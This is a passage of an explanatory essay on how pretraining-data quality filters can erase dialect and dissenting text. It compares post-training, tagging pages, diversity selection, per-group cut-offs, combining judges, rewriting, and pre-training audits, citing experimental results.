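A developer could also leave the corpus alone and teach the model pluralism afterwards, and there is some evidence that this works. Ziems and colleagues describe reward models that learn the preferences of a particular user or group, which can make a model more steerable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for training even a single small model to give several perspectives. In *AlignSurvey*, further training on social and survey data improved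 predictions of groups' answers and stances by 10% to 20%.

These results are most convincing for views that were already in the base model's training text, because post-training may then only need to make an answer the model has learned more likely. *AlignSurvey* doesn't test whether post-training would work as well if a filter had removed nearly all the text in which a group explains itself.

How much post-training could help probably depends on what is missing. If only the popularity of an opinion is missing, survey data can supply it, since a model can learn from a table that 12% of some group oppose a policy. If the missing position follows from general principles, the model may be able to work it out. For example, a model that understands utilitarianism could apply it to a new medical technology without having read any utilitarian on the subject.

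Reasons that come from experience are harder to replace. A model can't deduce from a survey percentage why widowed people in a rural district distrust a care service, or what happened when they complained. If the remaining text about them comes mostly from outsiders, post-training may teach the model to produce a fluent stereotype. The model's survey scores could improve at the same time, because multiple-choice questions record which answer people choose but not why.

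Sorensen and colleagues suggest pretraining on more text from the population a model should represent. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes another method, Modular Pluralism, which combines a general model with smaller models for particular communities. This could fill a gap left by filtering if the community models learn from text that the main corpus lacks, but developers would first have to find and keep that text.

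## How can a corpus be filtered without losing unconventional text?

Instead of discarding every page below a single cut-off, developers can label low-scoring pages and keep them, select for variety as well as quality, set separate cut-offs for different groups, combine scores from several judges, or rewrite pages. Experiments on these methods have mostly measured benchmark scores, so their value for preserving dialect and dissent is largely inferred from how they work. Developers can also drop filters altogether, but Mohri and colleagues found that this helps only with a large enough model and enough training.

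### Tagging pages instead of removing them

A developer who tags pages puts a short label at the start of each document and trains the model to predict the text that follows. The model learns what kind of text usually follows each label, so a prompt that begins with the label for good text leads it to write like the pages with that label. The model still learns words and facts from the other pages, but it doesn't have to imitate them.

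Suppose an AI judge tags half the pages on a question "high" and half "low", and a dissenting claim makes up 2% of the text on the high pages and 12% on the low ones. A model that reproduces these shares devotes 2% of its text to the claim when given the "high" tag, 12% when given "low" and 7% with no tag. A filter that kept only the high pages would also produce 2%. Tagging therefore differs little from filtering for people whose chatbot always runs with the "high" tag, but it lets someone change the tag and get text like the pages the judge rated low.

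In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this approach by marking segments of training text as good or bad according to a reward model. Of the five training objectives they compared, this one gave the best trade-off between acceptable output and general ability. Each segment was a sentence or a line, and the researchers kept the model from writing bad segments by setting the probability of the "bad" marker to zero (*Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024).

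The label can describe a page's source rather than its quality. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7 on ten tests after 160 billion tokens, the same as an ordinary model after 240 billion. Replacing each domain with a random string left the average at 56.7. The labels therefore seem to help by showing which pages belong together, which a developer can do without rating the writing. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large language model, was likewise trained with labels for content type, language, domain and source.

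Later experiments only partly support these gains. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) failed to reproduce Gao and colleagues' result with the same two-stage method. Full web addresses did speed up training when labelled and unlabelled text were mixed throughout, but quality scores gave no clear benefit. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that finer quality scores did help. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while scores rounded to three levels still made no difference. Both studies used FineWeb-Edu, from which a filter had already removed low-scoring pages, so neither tested tagging as a substitute for removal.

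Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, came closer. A large model rated each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and they converted the ratings into five labels from "low" to "high". On a corpus of mathematics text, they compared training on the top tier alone with training on the top two or three tiers, including the labels in every case. Keeping more tiers gave consistently better results, and the model trained on the top tier alone eventually got worse as it repeated the same text. The comparison left out the two lowest tiers, where a biased judge would put much of the unconventional text. They also found the quality labels noisier on Common Crawl than on mathematics and code.

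A model trained with labels can also come to depend on them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial grammars and tested them on unlabelled prompts. When the prompts were five symbols long, a model trained without labels completed 81% of the sequences grammatically, while one trained with the most detailed labels completed none. With 25 symbols, both completed about 82%. A model trained on labelled web text might similarly misjudge what kind of text a short question calls for.

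#### What a biased label teaches

A model trained with labels also learns the preferences of the judge that assigned them. In Cui and colleagues' code corpus, only about 3.5% of the documents had the top rating, and these tended to be templated and narrow in style. With the "high" label, the model solved 36.0% of the problems in one programming test, against 44.8% with "medium-low". In another test, a model trained on a broader mixture had learned to associate the "high" label with a naming convention unrelated to whether the code worked. With that label, it gave functions longer and more descriptive names, and 58.3% of its answers used a name other than the required one, against 3.9% without a label. When the name was right, its code passed slightly more often than code written without a label.

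A label may even affect how readily a model absorbs a statement. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements that each began with one of two random strings. Statements with the first string agreed with the rest of the training data, and those with the second contradicted it. When the model then trained on new statements, it absorbed those with the first string more readily. The difference was small but significant. If most pages labelled "low" are wrong, a model could learn to absorb less from the few that are right.

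Labels have a limited effect on what a model believes. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that documents with an explicit warning that they were false could still change a model's beliefs, and that the warnings weakened the beliefs only for egregious falsehoods. A model may therefore still learn a correct claim that was unfairly labeled, but a fair label may also fail to keep it from learning an error.

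### Selecting for variety

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* proposes choosing pages that differ from those already chosen. The method treats each page's embedding as a point in a space with many directions. A page's leverage score is

leverage = Σ *z*ᵢ² / (*σ*ᵢ² + *λ*),

where *z*ᵢ² is the share of the page that lies along direction *i*, *σ*ᵢ² is the share of the selected text along that direction, and *λ* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the selected text lies 75% along one direction, 24% along a second and 1% along a third. A page entirely along the first scores about 1.3, and a page entirely along the third scores about 100. The program takes the highest-scoring pages in a batch, updates the shares and repeats.

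The researchers compared this method with the DCLM filter by using each to select 40% of a cleaned crawl, then training 1.1-billion-parameter models on the text each kept. The diversity figure below is the Vendi score, roughly the number of equally common directions in the text. Lower loss is better.

| Selection method | Diversity | Average on seven general tests | Loss on code (bits per byte) |
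|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage scores | 203.8 | 48.9% | 2.56 |
| DCLM quality filter | 178.9 | 50.2% | 2.67 |
| Random pages | 168.1 | 47.7% | 2.73 |

The paper says that quality filtering causes "dimensional collapse", meaning that the selected pages spread over fewer directions, but its figures don't show this for the DCLM filter. The filtered text was more diverse than random pages on all seven of the paper's measures, and the model trained on it predicted code better than the model trained on random pages. The filtered text was less diverse only when compared with text selected by a method designed to maximise diversity.

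The evidence of a loss is better for other filters. A simple detector found 1,003 code pages in the random selection, 1,544 in the DCLM selection and 1,879 in the leverage selection. It found only 837 in the selection made by the QuRater filter and 712 in the one made by the Dolma3-fastText classifier. Every method kept the same share of pages, so dividing by the random count gives approximate retention ratios of 0.83 for QuRater and 0.71 for Dolma3-fastText. These counts are tiny for selections of about 12 million pages, so the detector's mistakes could affect the ratios.

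Selecting for variety lowered scores on the general tests by 1.3 points relative to the quality filter. It can also select garbled pages, because they too are unlike other pages, which is presumably why the researchers applied cleaning rules first. The method preserves only differences that the embedding model captures. That model might separate a poem from a product listing but place two opposite claims about a drug at almost the same point.

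### Separate cut-offs for each group

A developer can also rank pages within each dialect, region or topic and keep the same share of each. Experiments with topic mixes have shown that choosing pages within a good mix can raise test scores. Suppose judges' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and dialect pages score 0.47 lower on average. A cut-off of 1.28 keeps 10% of ordinary pages but only 4% of dialect pages. Lowering the cut-off to 0.81 for dialect pages keeps 10% of those too, which raises the retention ratio from 0.4 to 1.

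This works only if the developer can tell which pages are in the dialect. Suppose a crawl has 50,000 dialect pages, and a detector labels 60,000 pages as dialect, but only 18,000 of those labels are correct. That 30% share is about what Deas and colleagues' checks imply for confident African American Language (AAL) labels in C4. The developer keeps the top 10% of the labelled pages and applies the ordinary cut-off to the rest.

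| Method | Share of labelled pages kept | Share of all dialect pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | – | 4% |
| Separate cut-offs, perfect detector | 10% | 10% |
| Poor detector, wrong labels on ordinary pages | 10% | 4.4% |
| Poor detector, wrong labels on spam that scores below all dialect pages | 10% | 15% |

In the third row, ordinary pages take most of the places meant for the dialect. The developer's figures would still show equal retention, because an audit that uses the same detector repeats its mistakes. In the last row, the spam makes the labelled group larger but doesn't compete for places, so the developer keeps too much dialect text. Regions may be easier to identify, since many web addresses end in a country code, though plenty of sites use ".com".

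Equal retention is also the wrong target if one group's pages contain more spam. For opinions, a rule that kept 10% of the pages on each side of every dispute would mostly admit errors in fields where dissent is almost always wrong.

### Combining judges

Combining judges helps when they make different mistakes. If *k* judges have errors of equal variance *σ*² and each pair's errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

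*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*].

Averaging the scores of four judges halves the typical error if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 8% if the correlation is 0.8. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. If each of them marks a dialect page down by one point, the average score is also one point too low.

Using models from four companies may therefore add little independence. In the experiments described earlier, most large models favoured English answers, and several also favoured research that scales up an existing result. A small classifier trained on a large model's ratings adds even less independence. Judges built from different reference corpora are more promising. FineWeb-Edu's filter cut the share of personal blogs and comment sections, while the DCLM filter raised both.

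How a developer combines filters also affects which pages are kept. The top tenths selected by the DCLM filter and the benchmark-based filter described earlier overlapped by only 32%. Keeping pages that both select would leave 3.2% of the corpus, and keeping pages that either selects would leave 16.8%. The second rule protects good pages that one filter would reject, but it also lets in garbage that one filter would have removed. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes Nemotron-CC, a corpus built by combining several classifiers with rewriting to better balance quality and quantity.

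### Cutting or rewriting part of a page

Some pages contain useful text alongside a few bad lines. *FLUX* reports that rules for whole documents reduced one sample by 44.8%, to 23.4 billion tokens, and discarded good text along with the noise. Its pipeline instead applies C4's list of forbidden words to individual lines. In C4, that list removed a larger share of AAL pages than of other pages. Applying it line by line should save many AAL pages, although it would still delete the lines that contain the words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters individual tokens. In its experiments on removing medical knowledge, token filtering suppressed the unwanted ability as well as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities.

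A language model can also rewrite a page that a filter would reject. *Recycling the Web* (2025) did this with a 70-billion-parameter model, and adding the rewritten pages to filtered web text raised average scores across 22 tasks. The paper acknowledges the high cost but argues that developers can spread it over several models. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), combining good web pages with rewritten low-quality pages gave an average score of 48.6%, against 49.2% when the rewritten pages came from high-quality sources. The paper concludes that source quality matters more than new content, but a loss of 0.6 points is acceptable if the poorer pages contain facts that appear nowhere else.

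Rewriting seems likely to preserve facts better than voice. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* describes prompts that asked for clear, well-structured English in the style of sources like Wikipedia. A model that followed them would turn a recipe in AAL into standard English. *RePro* (2025) trains its rewriting model to be faithful to the source, but then filters the rewrites with the same quality function that selects ordinary pages. If that function gives dialect low scores, it will favour rewrites that have removed the dialect.

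Rewriting may also distort unpopular facts. The method in *Recycling the Web* relies on the model's knowledge and reasoning as well as its ability to rephrase, so the model could wrongly change a true claim that most of its training text contradicts.

Benchmark scores don't show whether rewriting a page removed claims or dialect features. To measure this, a developer could list the claims in a few hundred original pages, then count how many the rewrites keep and how many they add. Native speakers could count dialect features per 1,000 words in both versions. If a rewrite kept 19 of a page's 20 claims but none of its 30 dialect features, the developer could train on both versions.

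### What developers should still remove

Some text should be removed even if it is unconventional. This includes spam, which wastes training time, pages that reveal someone's address or medical history, and work whose authors don't want a company to use it. If speakers of a dialect opt out more often than others, the dialect's retention ratio will fall. Developers should then ask those speakers for text on terms they accept rather than override their choice.

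Keeping false text in a corpus does measurable harm. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false claims about capital cities. At a dose of 1,000, the models chose the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true text. Some models answered correctly when asked directly but still leaned towards the false answer in their choices.

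One study supports keeping some abusive text, though not private data or threats against real people. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on different amounts of toxic text. Training on more toxic text made the base models' output more toxic, but also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

A developer should record the reason for every removal. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether a group's pages were removed because of a privacy rule or a judge's preferences.

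### An audit before training

Developers can check a filter before training a model on its output. They could start by scoring the stance pairs described earlier, along with pairs of documents in two dialects that native speakers have checked for matching content. They should measure the average gap in scores and also count the pairs in which only one document passes the cut-off, because the gap affects the corpus only in those pairs.

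The next step is to measure retention ratios for real pages at every stage, including any repetition of high-scoring text, using labels that people have checked. If a filter keeps 40 of 1,000 verified dialect pages (4%) and 10% of all others, the ratio is 0.4, with a 95% margin of about 0.12 either way. Finding 1,000 such pages is the hard part, because if the dialect makes up 0.03% of a crawl, a random sample would have to include more than three million pages. A detector can find candidates for people to check, but the audit will omit any pages it misses, so the developer should add some from known sources.

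To test whether a filter favors some stances over others, the developer could choose perhaps 50 disputed questions and have people label relevant pages by the position they take. The developer could then compare the share of pages kept for each position within each question, since an overall ratio could hide a heavy loss on a single question.

People should also read some of what the filter discarded. If a random sample of 300 discarded pages contains nothing worth keeping, the share of good pages among all the discards is probably below 1%. But 1% of a billion discarded pages is 10 million, so the readers should also look at pages just below the cut-off and pages on which judges disagreed. The readers shouldn't see the scores, and some of them should know the dialects and subjects involved.

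The remedy depends on which test reveals the problem. If matched dialect pages get different scores, the developer needs a better judge or a separate cut-off. If matched pages score the same but the filter still removes real dialect pages, the developer has to decide whether the feature responsible, such as length or topic, is a good reason to remove them.

Finally, the developer should publish the reference corpus, the prompts, the cut-offs and the retention ratios with their margins of error, along with examples of discarded pages that contain no private information. The exact spam rules could go only to outside auditors, since spammers could exploit them. Even a company that keeps its filters secret could publish its retention ratios, because they give competitors little to copy.
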